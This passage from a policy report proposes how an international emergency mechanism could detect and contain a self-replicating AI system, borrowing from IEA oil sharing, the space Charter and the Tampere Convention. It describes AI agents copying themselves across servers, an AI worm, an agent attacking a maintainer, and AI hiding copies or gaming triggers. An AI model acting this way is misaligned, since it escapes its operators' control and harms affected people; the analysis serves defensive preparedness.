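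If registered users can call for help, the call can come from whoever notices the problem first. In July 2026 that was a company, Hugging Face. If it had been a registered user of an emergency mechanism, it could have called without waiting for a government to take an interest. Frequent calls also keep the staff in practice. The space Charter has averaged 38 activations a year since 2000, according to its *24th Annual Report of the Charter*. But a company might call to embarrass a competitor or to get free technical help, so a call should start only steps that do little damage if the caller is wrong.

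A vote suits expensive measures because it gives the governments that have to carry them out a say in the decision. A vote can also be quick. IEA members held an extraordinary meeting on 10 March 2026, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *IEA Vows Oil Release To Ease Pressure From Middle East Conflict*, and announced the record oil release the next day. A vote also need not stop a willing member from acting alone. Japan said before the decision that it would release oil regardless, according to Bloomberg's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026).

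The IEA's 1974 treaty requires its Governing Board to be unanimous when adopting emergency measures that the treaty does not list. If an AI mechanism had the same rule, any member could block a measure devised during an emergency, so members would do better to list the possible measures beforehand.

Activation by default deals with deadlock. Under Article 19 of the oil treaty, the response goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, so nobody has to gather votes or publicly accuse another government. Two other details would be useful for AI. Members vote separately on each trigger, so stopping one measure does not stop the others. Stopping the response takes a special majority, but the Board can reverse that decision by an ordinary one. In an AI emergency the evidence could change within hours, and it should be easier to restart a response than to stop it. The rule's weakness is that it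 depends on the technical staff and the data they can get.

### Response times and the speed of copying

In the table below, the "Call" column gives the time from the start of the emergency to the first request for joint action. The other columns give times from that request unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Call | Decision | First contribution | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear assistance, Panama, 2001 | After some patients had died | Within 3 days | Team due to leave on day 4 | Preliminary conclusions by day 11 |
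| Oil treaty, as written | No request needed | Up to 8 days after the finding | Up to 23 days after the finding | Never tested |
| Oil release, 2026 | 10 days | 1 day | About a week | Almost a year, if the last deliveries are on time |
| Space Charter, earthquake in Türkiye and Syria, 2023 | 2 hours 47 minutes | Immediate | Next day | First map most often within 4 days (2024 records) |
| Conficker group, 2009 | 10 weeks | 6 days | 15 days | 9 weeks, for blocking addresses only |
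| EU Cybersecurity Reserve, as written | Depends on the national authority | Reply within 48 hours | Not public | Not public |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | About 3 months, until health workers recognised it | About 5 months later, for the emergency declaration | About 2 weeks after recognition | Months, with most large-scale help after the declaration |

The earthquake times come from Airbus (2023), whose satellites took part. For the 2026 release, the extraordinary meeting counts as the call, and the IEA reported the first deliveries soon after the decision. The cases are too different to rank, but several lost more time before the call than between the call and the decision. Changing the activation rule would not have shortened the delay before the call.

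An AI system could spread much faster than most of these mechanisms have acted. In the trial by Air and colleagues, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured a slower pace in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Over 15 runs in an isolated network of 33 machines, their AI-driven worm had copied itself to an average of about 20 machines after seven days. Ordinary worms can be even faster because they don't have to work out a new attack for each machine. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017.

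The two AI trials lead to very different estimates of how fast an AI could spread. One of the models that Air and colleagues tested succeeded in a third of its attempts to copy itself. If every copy tried once an hour with that success rate, and suitable machines never ran out, one copy would become about 1,000 in a day and about a million in two. At the average pace in the other trial, roughly one new machine every eight hours, the AI would reach only three more machines in a day and six in two.

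Neither figure is a forecast. Both trials used deliberately vulnerable machines without active defences. Air and colleagues also told their agent where to find each target, and they think finding exposed servers with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle in the real world. Guan and colleagues' worm spread at a steady rate at first and then slowed, which is some evidence against the figure of a million.

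A decision within 48 hours would still be useful against the slower system. Against the faster one, members could rely only on steps they had authorised in advance. Detection may also take longer than either. Air and colleagues cite an industry median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion.

### A hypothetical case in three countries

Suppose an AI agent is running on rented servers in countries A, B and C, and its operator can no longer stop it. Hospitals in A report computer break-ins, which investigators trace to the servers. A and B acknowledge the problem, but C's government says the servers on its territory are doing ordinary commercial work. All three countries belong to an emergency mechanism with 20 members.

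If only an affected state can start the action, A and B can ask for help and clear their own servers, but C doesn't ask, so the copies there remain and can spread back. The IAEA has faced a similar problem. While Iran was under attack, its nuclear regulator did not respond to the agency's emergency centre, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA: Nuclear diplomacy is hard, but never impossible*. The agency then used satellite images to confirm damage at the Natanz enrichment plant. Satellite images can't show what software a server is running, so investigators in A and B would need network records or the cooperation of the company that owns the servers in C.

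If registered users could make a call, that company could raise the alarm even though its government will not. Analysts in other countries could start work within hours. They would get stuck when they needed someone to disconnect the servers, because a call gives the user a service but gives nobody the power to issue orders in C. If the mechanism copied the Charter and registered mainly national authorities, the company could not make the call, but A's authority still could, based on what had happened in A.

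A and B would vote in favour and C against. If the rule is unanimity, the proposal fails. Under a simple majority, A and B need nine more votes from the other 17 governments, which may have seen no harm at home and may not want to offend C. Some would probably ask for more evidence, and the copies would keep spreading while they waited.

Under activation by default, C could not stop the response on its own, but it could withhold the server records that the staff need to make a finding. Sweden's request in 1979 failed at the same stage because there was no finding. The oil treaty partly addresses this problem by letting its staff act on a loss that they can "reasonably" expect. An AI treaty could let the staff base a finding on evidence from A and B and on what they can reasonably infer about C. The response would then be formally active in all three countries, but it would stall when C had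 to carry it out.

Activation by default would achieve the most in this case, because C cannot stop it by vetoing it or staying silent. But under any of the rules, the servers in C would stay connected if its government objected to disconnecting them.

### What could be measured

Members never used the oil treaty's trigger, even though it was defined as a percentage and oil had an agreed unit and decades of statistics. AI has no comparable unit. Counting a system's copies would be unreliable because investigators can count only the copies they have found, and a capable system might hide the rest. Air and colleagues list signs that a system is copying itself, including very large file transfers and unusual use of AI chips. These signs are good reasons to investigate, but ordinary AI businesses produce them every day, so they would be poor triggers for joint action.

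Most existing thresholds measure damage. California's law sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the EU's rules for computer failures in finance, which use lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or effects in two member states. A bank can check those figures quickly. An AI mechanism could borrow the count of affected countries, but a trigger based on damage would still be met late if a system were spreading unnoticed.

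Simple yes-or-no conditions would probably work better than a number. For example, the staff could make a finding when two laboratories have independently confirmed copies in at least two countries and the operator has tried and failed to stop them. The condition about the operator needs a fallback because the operator may be unknown. In one incident in the test by Gomez and colleagues, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. The condition could therefore also count as met if no operator comes forward within a few hours.

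Some harms have no clear beginning, such as the gradual manipulation of many users. For these, Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal rise above the usual rate, as banks do with fraud. Developers would first have to agree on categories and collect comparable data long enough to establish that rate.

Whatever the trigger, someone has to report it. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most of the early signs and have the least incentive to report them. The EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That is short for a regulatory deadline, but a system that copies itself every hour could go through 48 generations in that time. A mechanism for such cases would need reports within hours, from companies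 that rent out servers as well as developers.

False alarms would probably outnumber real emergencies. A monitor that gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 produces between three and four false alarms in ten years. If one real emergency occurs in that time, nearly four in five alarms are false.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. A mistaken call to the space Charter wastes some satellite time, and governments can buy back oil they did not need to release, perhaps at a loss. Cutting off a few rented servers for a day would annoy their customers. Shutting down a large data centre by mistake could interrupt hospitals and payments, and members might be slower to respond the next time. Gruetzemacher considers automatic activation generally unsuitable for the most severe measures, because a false positive could do so much harm. Publishing an exact trigger is also risky,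 because a hostile government or a capable AI system could set it off deliberately or stay just below it.

### Cheap steps by default, costly steps by vote

Members can choose different rules for different measures, as the IEA's treaty does. Oil sharing and the first cuts in demand start by default, but once countries' obligations to draw on their reserves reach half of the required total, the staff report again and the Board must decide by special majority what to do next. Gruetzemacher likewise proposes that each more severe step against a hostile AI system should require authorisation from more senior officials.

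An AI mechanism could have three levels. The time limits here are only illustrations.

| Level | Steps | What starts them | What ends them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert all contact points, save server records, begin joint analysis | A call by any registered user | They lapse after 7 days unless the staff renew them |
| 2 | Cut network access for servers known to run copies, suspend the accounts that rent them | A technical finding, unless members vote to stop | They lapse after 72 hours unless the staff renew the finding |
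| 3 | Shut down whole data centres or parts of a network | A vote in favour | A finding that the threat is gone, or a vote; members must vote again every 14 days |

At level 2 the servers stay switched on. The owner can reconnect them after a false alarm, and investigators can examine them if the alarm was real.

Gruetzemacher would choose the procedure by the cause of the emergency, with automatic circuit breakers for accidents and authorised escalation against a hostile system. This distinction is sound when the cause is clear, but it may be unclear in the first hours, when officials will usually find it easier to judge the downsides of a step and whether they can undo it.

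The design of the circuit breakers also depends on the cost of a shutdown. Gruetzemacher wants them to fail safe, so that the system disconnects if someone tampers with the breaker. This is sensible for a handful of servers, but in a large data centre it would let an attacker cause a shutdown by sabotaging the breaker.

The most serious objection to a graded scheme is that the vote at level 3 may come too late. Members could save time by convening their representatives at the first call, so that they are already meeting when the staff report a finding. They could also authorise the staff in advance to take a level 3 step for a few hours while governments vote. Gruetzemacher suggests that the most extreme measures may need a protocol that takes effect if nobody can reach the people in charge. Members would have to limit any such protocol very tightly, because a damaged cable can also cut off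 contact with a government.

In the three-country case, a call from A would start the analysis, and a finding would trigger the cutoff of the servers in A and B, possibly within hours. C would still have its copies, but the other members would have evidence from a joint investigation when they voted on the next step, instead of only conflicting claims from two governments.

### How the action ends

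Some joint actions simply expire. NASA's *Disasters Activations* lists the Charter's response to a flood in Kyrgyzstan as running from 29 May to 12 June 2026. The oil treaty has a more formal procedure, in which any member can ask the staff to find that the loss has fallen below the trigger. If the staff do so, officials and the Board have up to nine days to review the finding before the measures lapse by default. The Board can also end the measures without a finding, again by special majority.

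Ending an emergency action too early would be more dangerous with AI than with oil. If a shortage returns, members can release more oil, provided they have some left. An AI system that survives containment can restart, and Gruetzemacher notes that it may have learned from the first attempt to contain it. An automatic end is therefore fine for an alert but risky for a shutdown. Having no deadline is also risky, because a shutdown could drag on if no official wants the blame for lifting it. With regular votes, governments would have to reconsider the shutdown.

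The staff could never prove that no copy was left, but they could apply a test that others can check, such as a quiet period in which monitoring finds no new copies. That period should be several times as long as the system takes to spread. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, the worm went through about five generations of copies in a week, so one day without new copies would have been very weak evidence that it was gone. Dormant copies could outlast any quiet period, so monitoring would have to continue after the restart. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnostic checks before they return to normal operation.

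Members would also have to decide whether to wait for country C. If they keep their data centres closed until C's servers are clean, C's government, which denies there is an emergency, will control when everyone else can reopen. If they reopen sooner, they will have to keep blocking traffic from the affected servers in C, perhaps for months, and any member that stops blocking could let the copies back in.

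## What members would pledge and how readiness would be tested

To act on an AI emergency, members would need people, tools and legal powers. States register radiation teams for nuclear accidents, and IEA members hold emergency oil stocks. An AI mechanism would need a wider range of pledges, and private companies own most of what it would use.

### What each pledge could do

| Possible pledge | Main owners | Does use in one country leave less for another? | Does it help if only some members take part? |
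|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Developers, security firms, AI institutes, outside evaluators | Yes | Yes, one good team can work out how a system spreads |
| Forensic and detection tools | Developers, security firms | Hardly, because copying software costs almost nothing | Yes |
| Spare computing power | Cloud companies, developers, public research centres | Yes | Yes, every machine adds to the total |
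| Software fixes | Whoever maintains the software | No | One author is enough, but every owner must install the fix |
| Engineers and equipment for recovery | Security firms, hardware suppliers, governments | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension of accounts, servers or network access | Cloud and network companies | No | Only partly, because copies elsewhere can spread back |

Investigators who can work out from computer records what an AI system has done are the closest match to nuclear assistance teams. There are few of them, and an investigator helping one hospital network can't help another at the same time. But they can do much of the work from their own offices if someone sends them the records.

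Governments can also lose investigators they had relied on. The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service, but the government dissolved the board in early 2025. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Brackett, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has lost staff too. A pledge should therefore name a particular team and lapse unless the member renews it.

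As with satellite images, one owner of a detection tool can serve every member at little extra cost. That owner will often be an AI company. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in a November 2026 exercise with help from OpenAI, which gave the alliance access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI. If members' only tool came from the company whose model had caused the emergency, the tool might share the model's flaws, and the company might play down the findings. Registering tools from at least two unrelated developers would reduce these risks.

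Spare computing power is the closest match to oil. Members could use it to analyse a system, or to run a hospital's software while engineers clean the hospital's own servers. If one member sends nothing, others can send more. But nobody can store computing time, so a cloud company would be pledging to interrupt its ordinary customers' work at short notice.

A software fix works only if it is well written and the owners of affected systems install it promptly. The Conficker worm infected millions of machines even though a patch was available. Members could at least pledge to install urgent fixes on public systems within a set number of hours.

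### Why switching off servers differs from releasing oil

When one IEA member fails to deliver its oil, the others can release more to make up for it. Members of an AI mechanism couldn't make up for a failure of containment this way, because containment is only as strong as the weakest member's effort.

Suppose an AI system has 200 copies in each of five countries, and four of the countries switch off every server that runs one. Those four countries cannot remove the 200 copies in the fifth by doing more on their own servers.

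Those 200 may also multiply. If the number of copies doubles every *d* hours and members remove a share *s* of them, the number returns to its earlier level after *d* × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) hours. If each copy tried to copy itself every hour, succeeded one time in three, as in the trial by Air and colleagues, and had no shortage of machines, the number would double about every 2.4 hours.

| Share of copies removed | Copies left out of 1,000 | Time until there are 1,000 again |
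|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 5.6 hours |
| 90% | 100 | 8 hours |
| 99% | 10 | 16 hours |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

This case is pessimistic because real defences would slow the copies, and the four countries could block traffic from the affected servers in the fifth. Even in this case, members gain a few hours, in which they could install a fix that stops the copies from returning.

Pledges from companies might cover more machines than pledges from governments. A large cloud company may be able to suspend an account in all its data centres from one office, much as three companies could block every domain that the first version of Conficker used. Such pledges would not cover small hosting firms, private data centres or home computers. To be useful, a pledge to suspend service would have to list the data centres it covers, the staff on duty and the longest it could take to cut off an account.

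### How the IEA brought the oil companies in

Governments learned in the crisis of 1973–74 that they could not share oil without the oil companies. According to the IEA's history, only the companies had the data on imports and stocks and the expertise to design and run a sharing system. They also controlled much of the oil, along with the tankers and refineries. By 1994 about 40 companies, handling an estimated 70 per cent of the international oil supply, were cooperating with the agency.

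The agency set up an Industry Advisory Board in early 1975, with members from nearly 20 companies. The board gives advice and practical help but leaves decisions to the agency. If an emergency activated oil sharing, supply experts from the companies would move to the agency's Paris offices to match offers of oil with countries that needed it. They would remain company employees but answer only to the agency during this work.

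Companies also agreed to fill in emergency questionnaires about their shipments, production and stocks, and to send this confidential information straight to the agency as well as to governments.

An AI mechanism could prepare similar questionnaires for cloud companies and developers. Investigators would want to know which accounts had rented the affected machines, where else those accounts were active, and which other computers had received very large files. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents, but participation is voluntary. Agreeing on the questions beforehand would save time even if companies could still refuse to answer.

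The oil model needs an important change because oil companies seldom caused the shortages they advised on, whereas an AI developer may be responsible for the emergency. In the 1980s, US auditors at the GAO noted that industry had significant influence on the IEA, although governments made the final decisions. A developer whose model is involved should have to supply information but should not advise the staff on whether to make a finding.

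### The legal protection companies asked for

Oil companies delayed their part in some of the IEA's early preparations because they feared antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from colluding. If rival companies shared confidential data and redirected cargoes together, someone could sue them in the United States for three times the damage.

In December 1975, Congress gave companies working with the International Energy Agency (IEA) an antitrust defence. The statute, 42 U.S.C. 6272 ("International voluntary agreements"), provides the only route to antitrust immunity for this work. The Energy Secretary sets the procedures, with the Attorney General's approval, after both have consulted the Federal Trade Commission and the Secretary of State. Companies have to keep records, give notice of meetings and accept government monitors. The IEA sometimes found these rules burdensome.

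The defence was also temporary. Between June 1979 and March 1984 Congress extended it ten times, three times by only a month. It passed three of these extensions after the previous deadline, the last of them eleven weeks late. Congress removed that deadline in 1985, but the IEA's history describes new worries about expiry during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, and the renewal came into force just in time.

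The scope of the defence lagged behind the IEA's procedures for 14 years. Members adopted their flexible procedure for releasing stocks in 1984, but the U.S. Code still protected only work on oil sharing, which members had never used, and on the IEA's information system. In 1998, Congress extended the wording to "international emergency response provisions". An AI law that protected only one named procedure could become outdated in the same way.

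In Europe, companies first relied on a 1976 letter from the European Commission's head of competition policy, which said their planned cooperation was compatible with the rules if they met certain conditions. By the early 1980s they doubted that a letter would protect them if a member state or a private party sued. The Commission granted a formal ten-year exemption in 1983 and renewed it in 1994.

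#### A court that had heard no cases

The companies also wanted a way to settle disputes, and in 1977 the Industry Advisory Board proposed a centre like the World Bank's, which hears disputes between investors and states. Companies were especially worried that compulsory supply orders might force them to break contracts with other customers. Governments agreed to consider the effect on companies before issuing such an order, but refused to accept liability for the cost.

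The International Energy Agency created a Dispute Settlement Centre in July 1980 to hear disputes between buyers and sellers, or between companies exchanging oil. The centre could hear a dispute only if it concerned a transaction made during emergency oil sharing and both sides consented in writing. It could not hear a company's claim against a government. The centre had heard no cases when the agency wrote its history in 1994, because members had never activated oil sharing.

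#### What AI and cloud companies would need

AI and cloud companies would probably ask for four things:

- permission for competitors to share incident data and suspend the same customer together, in exercises as well as emergencies
- protection from customers' claims when they suspend service because of a formal finding
- permission to hand over customer records that contracts or privacy law would otherwise keep confidential
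- a quick way to compensate customers who lose service by mistake

The oil centre is a poor model for compensation because a hospital that loses its server in an AI emergency has not bought or sold anything under the mechanism and never agreed to arbitration. Making the cloud company pay for the hospital's losses would give the company a reason to hesitate before every suspension, but if nobody pays, the hospital bears the cost of protecting everyone else. Members could pay into a common fund, but they would be accepting the kind of liability that oil-importing governments refused.

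Legal protection also creates risks. The largest cloud companies could use an emergency to shut out a smaller rival, or a careless company could use a finding to excuse its own mistakes. The protection should not cover negligence. Government monitors and written records would be worth some delay in normal times, but during an emergency the monitors would have to be on call with everyone else.

### Checking pledges on paper

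The IEA's monthly stock figures show which members hold too little oil, but not how much of that oil their governments could use. GAO's *Effectiveness of Members' Oil Stocks and Demand Restraint Measures* (1989) recalculated the stocks, excluding oil that companies needed to keep their pipes and refineries running and commercial oil that nobody had set aside for emergencies.

On average, members held 76 days of usable emergency stocks in January 1987, although the treaty required 90 days of reserves. Two members had none, and nine had 51 days or fewer. Most of these countries still met the treaty's requirement, because it also counted oil outside these usable stocks. In 1986 the United States had proposed that members commit to 90 days of usable stocks under government control. Few supported the idea, partly because of the cost.

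An AI mechanism could make the same mistake with computing power. A company might pledge 10,000 chips that paying customers were already using. The useful figure would be the number it could free within, say, six hours. Members could publish totals and the date of the last test but keep the details confidential, so attackers could not tell which country had the weakest response.

Officials can check the rest through peer review. IEA review teams usually include agency staff and two or more senior officials from other member governments. They examine a country's legal powers, its procedures for releasing stocks, its data and how it makes decisions. US State Department officials told the GAO auditors that reviewers should visit each country and read the manuals its officials would use. An AI review team could ask to see the order a government would send to a data centre and find out who could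 sign it at night.

#### A register of promises

Members could list teams and tools in a register like the IAEA's for nuclear assistance. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a broader scheme for AI, in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would all file plans with a public authority. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do, and what resources it had committed. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps, and an independent panel would choose the scenarios.

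Mengesha argues that companies invest too little in readiness because they would bear the costs while everyone shared the benefits. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments on climate cooperation, people who did not know where a dangerous threshold lay stopped contributing, even though they wanted the group to succeed. Published plans could help by giving each company some idea of what the others would do.

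The plans would also have financial consequences. A company that filed a good plan might get access to public computing power or government contracts, and one that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. But companies would write their own triggers, and with money at stake they would have good reason to choose ones they would almost never meet. The authority would therefore need the power to reject a plan.

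For technical standards, members could start with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. It advises organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents to build ways to stop the agents quickly, restrict the channels the agents could use to copy their own weights, and run drills. It also recommends collecting evidence and checking containment before the agents resume work. These practices mainly prepare a company to control its own agents, so a register would need further standards for helping other organisations.

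### What the oil-sharing tests left out

The IEA ran seven tests of its oil-sharing system between 1976 and 1992. Company experts came to Paris, officials calculated which countries owed oil to others, and participants practised matching offers without moving any oil.

The fifth test took place in autumn 1985 after a year and a half of planning. According to GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the Fifth Allocation System Test* (1987), nearly all participants thought it had met its aim of training staff. The International Energy Agency redistributed more oil on paper than in any earlier test. But governments had removed many of the hardest parts of a real emergency. They used old data, left out price negotiations between companies and did not practise compulsory supply orders.

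The United States had pushed for a smaller test, partly because other members had criticised its performance in the previous one. It wanted to do well, so it required its companies to "volunteer" so much oil that the agency could not use it all and had to give much of it back. In earlier tests, agency staff had constantly had to ask companies for more.

The test also missed much of the US oil industry. Companies that did not regularly report to the IEA accounted for about half of American oil production and 45 per cent of imports, but none had been trained in the system. If voluntary offers fell short, the United States planned to rely on compulsory orders, for which it had no tested procedure.

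Even so, the test exposed faults. Trading partners reported figures that did not match, and some companies offered types of oil that the recipient could not use. In a separate 1988 test of the flexible procedure, 15 members practised releasing stocks early. The GAO auditors concluded that this test increased confidence in members' ability to release oil, but did not establish that they would do so in an emergency.

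Those running an AI mechanism would also be tempted to make its tests easy. They could separate training from assessment, because staff need exercises in which they can make mistakes without embarrassing their government, and members also need unannounced tests with published results. Smaller cloud companies should take part in both, because an AI system could move to whichever company was least prepared.

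### AI emergency exercises in 2025 and 2026

None of the exercises made public in 2025 and 2026 appears to have had several governments practise containing an AI system together.

| Exercise | Participants | Emergency | Did several governments respond together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "Robot Insurgency" exercise, published October 2025 | Simulated US National Security Council | Cyberattack by rogue AI agents | No |
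| G7 financial exercise, May 2026 | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators | Large cyberattack across the G7 | Yes |
| Cyber Europe, June 2026 | About 5,000 experts from the EU, industry and partner countries | Cyberattacks on railways and shipping | Yes |
| European AI exercises, published July 2026 | Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Criminals using an AI model for cyberattacks | No, each country held its own |
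| NATO's Crossed Swords, November 2026 | Military cyber operators | Military operations in which AI was a tool | Yes |

The European AI exercises offer the most useful evidence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran one in each country. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it.

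Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what kind of crisis they faced. They could not independently judge the model's risks and had to rely on what the developer told them. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model whose weights anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over the first developer. Officials wanted to cooperate with other countries, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

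These were discussions among 45 to 60 people about an invented case, so they are weak evidence of how fast a real response would be. They do support preparing thresholds and independent expertise in advance. The second half also suggests that a mechanism should not depend entirely on developers' pledges, since a developer cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Cloud companies could still suspend the accounts that run it.

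The two large civilian exercises tested cooperation across borders, but their published scenarios did not centre on an AI system. U.S. Treasury (2026) calls the G7 exercise of 18 May a success and says the group will now hold such exercises more often. The exercise followed one in 2024 and simulated a large attack across all the G7 countries, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 サイバー・エキスパート・グループによる 2026 年クロスボーダー協調演習実施* (2026). Cyber Europe took place on 10 and 11 June, and its partner countries included Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, according to Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU’s first cyber defence test* (2026) reports that it also tested the EU's reserve of contracted responders.

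On 16 October Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop drills on AI risks in finance, but officials had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The official communiqué said only that ministers had discussed the most advanced models and how to strengthen collective preparedness, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*. Private banks may take part, depending on the scenarios, InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) reports.

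### What a containment exercise should measure

A test of containment should report the slowest member's time as well as the average. Suppose 19 of 20 members disconnect their affected servers in two hours and the last takes three days. The average is only five and a half hours, but copies can keep spreading from the last country for the full three days.

Each member would also have to be very reliable. If each of 20 members has a 95 per cent chance of acting on time, independently of the others, all 20 will do so only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, the figure rises to 82 per cent. The response to the IAEA's test messages in 2024 was far below either level.

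The exercise must not cause an emergency. Several of the 2026 incidents began as security tests, and the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA advises organisations to use AI agents to attack their own controls only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. Members could put a harmless marker file on servers they own and, without warning, ask cloud companies to find and disconnect those servers. One company could play a firm that refuses, so that its government has to practise issuing a compulsory order.

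## Terms for acting on foreign territory and alongside rivals

A government can order a company at home to disconnect a server, but it needs another government's agreement to act on a server abroad. The nuclear assistance convention settles many of the terms for cross-border help before anyone asks for it. A treaty on emergency telecommunications adds rules for private helpers and for the licences and customs checks that slow them down.

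### The Tampere Convention

Relief teams often arrive after an earthquake with satellite telephones and radios that they have no licence to use or that customs officers will not release. The *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation* is meant to remove these obstacles. Delegates from 75 countries adopted it unanimously in June 1998, according to *A Life-Saving Treaty*, a page by ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

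To remove obstacles for equipment and operators, the treaty suggests that a country exempt them from its rules, approve them in advance, accept another country's approval or waive the rules for the length of the emergency. Each party must tell the UN Emergency Relief Coordinator what it has done, and the Coordinator circulates the information so that helpers know the rules before they travel. But parties need only act "when possible" and within their national law. Customs and export controls also stay in force, so an official who holds up a satellite dish may be acting legally.

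The treaty's definition of a disaster includes serious disruption caused by human activity. An AI emergency that disabled a country's telephone network would probably qualify. The treaty could help bring in replacement equipment, but it contains nothing about stopping the AI system.

Tampere required the consent of 30 countries and took effect in January 2005. The Dutch government's treaty database now lists 50 parties, including Canada, France, India and the United Kingdom. Saudi Arabia joined most recently, in June 2025. Another 31 countries, including the United States, Russia and Germany, signed but never ratified it, and China never signed. Haiti and Nepal, which suffered devastating earthquakes in 2010 and 2015 respectively, are also among the 31 that never ratified.

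It is hard to tell how often governments have relied on the treaty. ITU regularly supplies governments with satellite equipment after disasters, according to *Tampere Convention*, a set of background slides, but that does not show whether the treaty got any of it through customs faster. ITU also describes the treaty as requiring states to inventory their resources, but the text lets each state decide whether to list specific ones. Tampere is therefore more useful to an AI mechanism as a source of wording than as evidence that the wording works.

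### Consent and command

Under both treaties, help begins only when the requesting state agrees to it, and Tampere lets that state reject any part of an offer. In an AI emergency, it may be unclear whose agreement counts. Suppose a system built in France is running on servers in Brazil that an American company owns and a Japanese customer rents. Waiting for all four governments to agree would waste hours. Only Brazil's consent should be required, because the machines are under its law. The other three should be required to supply information but unable to block the response.

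Under Tampere, a state may ask a company or aid organisation for help without going through the helper's home government. In this case, Brazil could contact the French developer directly, although French law would still limit what the developer could send.

Members could also consent to some steps when they join. For example, they might agree that a formal finding allows cloud companies to send certain server records to the mechanism's staff. The agreed steps would have to be specific. A general promise to allow "necessary measures" would be easier to draft, but a government would have good reason to withdraw it the first time other members interpreted it broadly.

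Police and security firms have already had to decide how much consent a remote clean-up needs. In 2021 German police used servers they had taken over to send a removal file to Emotet-infected computers in many countries. When the French security firm Sekoia gained control of an address that the PlugX worm contacted, it let each country choose whether to have its infected machines cleaned. Sekoia's method respects sovereignty, but it leaves the worm in place wherever a government refuses or doesn't answer. That may be tolerable for a worm its makers have abandoned, but it would be dangerous with a system that is still spreading.

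The nuclear convention puts the requesting state in charge on its own territory, and Tampere preserves the same right. That control is easier to enforce when the helpers are physically present. An engineer working from another country could delete files on a server before the host knew. Under an AI mechanism, the host's staff would need to open and watch each remote session and be able to cut it off, and both sides would need to keep a record. For the most sensitive networks, the foreign team could suggest commands for local engineers to type. This would be slower, but governments might accept it sooner.

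No single host country can direct a shutdown that has to happen in several countries at once. Each government could keep command within its own territory and let the joint staff set the time.

The Tampere Convention also lets either side end the help at any time by written notice, after which they must consult on how to finish safely. A host that dismissed its foreign helpers during an AI emergency could leave the system half contained. The host should keep the right to dismiss them, but promise to leave existing blocks in place for a fixed period, perhaps 72 hours, while other members prepare.

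### Cost

A state that wants payment for its help under the Tampere Convention must put the terms in writing beforehand, and it can do this by referring to a published price list. The UN coordinator has to prepare a model payment agreement so that negotiations don't delay the help. Companies that help can use the same rules. These terms would suit an AI emergency well, because cloud companies publish their prices and security firms have standard rates.

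Charging the host could backfire, however. If a poor country has copies of a dangerous system on its servers, a bill for foreign engineers gives it a reason to refuse them, even though the copies threaten everyone else. Richer members would do better to pay for this help. They could still charge for work that mainly benefits the host, such as rebuilding a ministry's network.

### Immunity for people who never cross the border

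The nuclear convention gives immunity to foreign personnel whom the host has accepted. Tampere also gives it to organisations, including companies, but excludes those based in the host country. An American cloud company would therefore get no immunity for helping the United States, even if it were the only company that could suspend the right accounts. An AI treaty should also protect local companies when they act at the authorities' request.

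Many countries make unauthorised access to a computer a crime, so a remote responder could break a country's law without going there. Immunity would have to cover remote work, but only for the machines, tasks and dates the host had approved. Responders may also break their own country's law, since export controls can prohibit sending certain software abroad. Tampere's advance approval is worth copying here. Before any emergency, a government could license a named team to send specified tools to partner authorities.

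About 20 parties have opted out of the nuclear convention's list of immunities, but none has opted out of Tampere's immunity article. This is probably because Tampere requires a state to grant immunity only "to the extent permitted by its national law", so a reluctant government has no need to opt out. That wording also means a team cannot know how well it is protected without consulting a local lawyer. Requiring each member to write a short list of protections into its own law before joining would probably attract fewer members but would save time in an emergency.

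### When a shutdown harms people in a third country

Suppose Ireland shuts down a data centre after a formal finding, and a hospital in Kenya loses access to its patient records for a day. The nuclear convention makes the requesting state handle third parties' claims, but Ireland may not have requested help, and may have acted mainly to protect others. The Tampere Convention has no article on liability for damage. If everyone who took part in the shutdown had immunity, the hospital might have nobody to sue.

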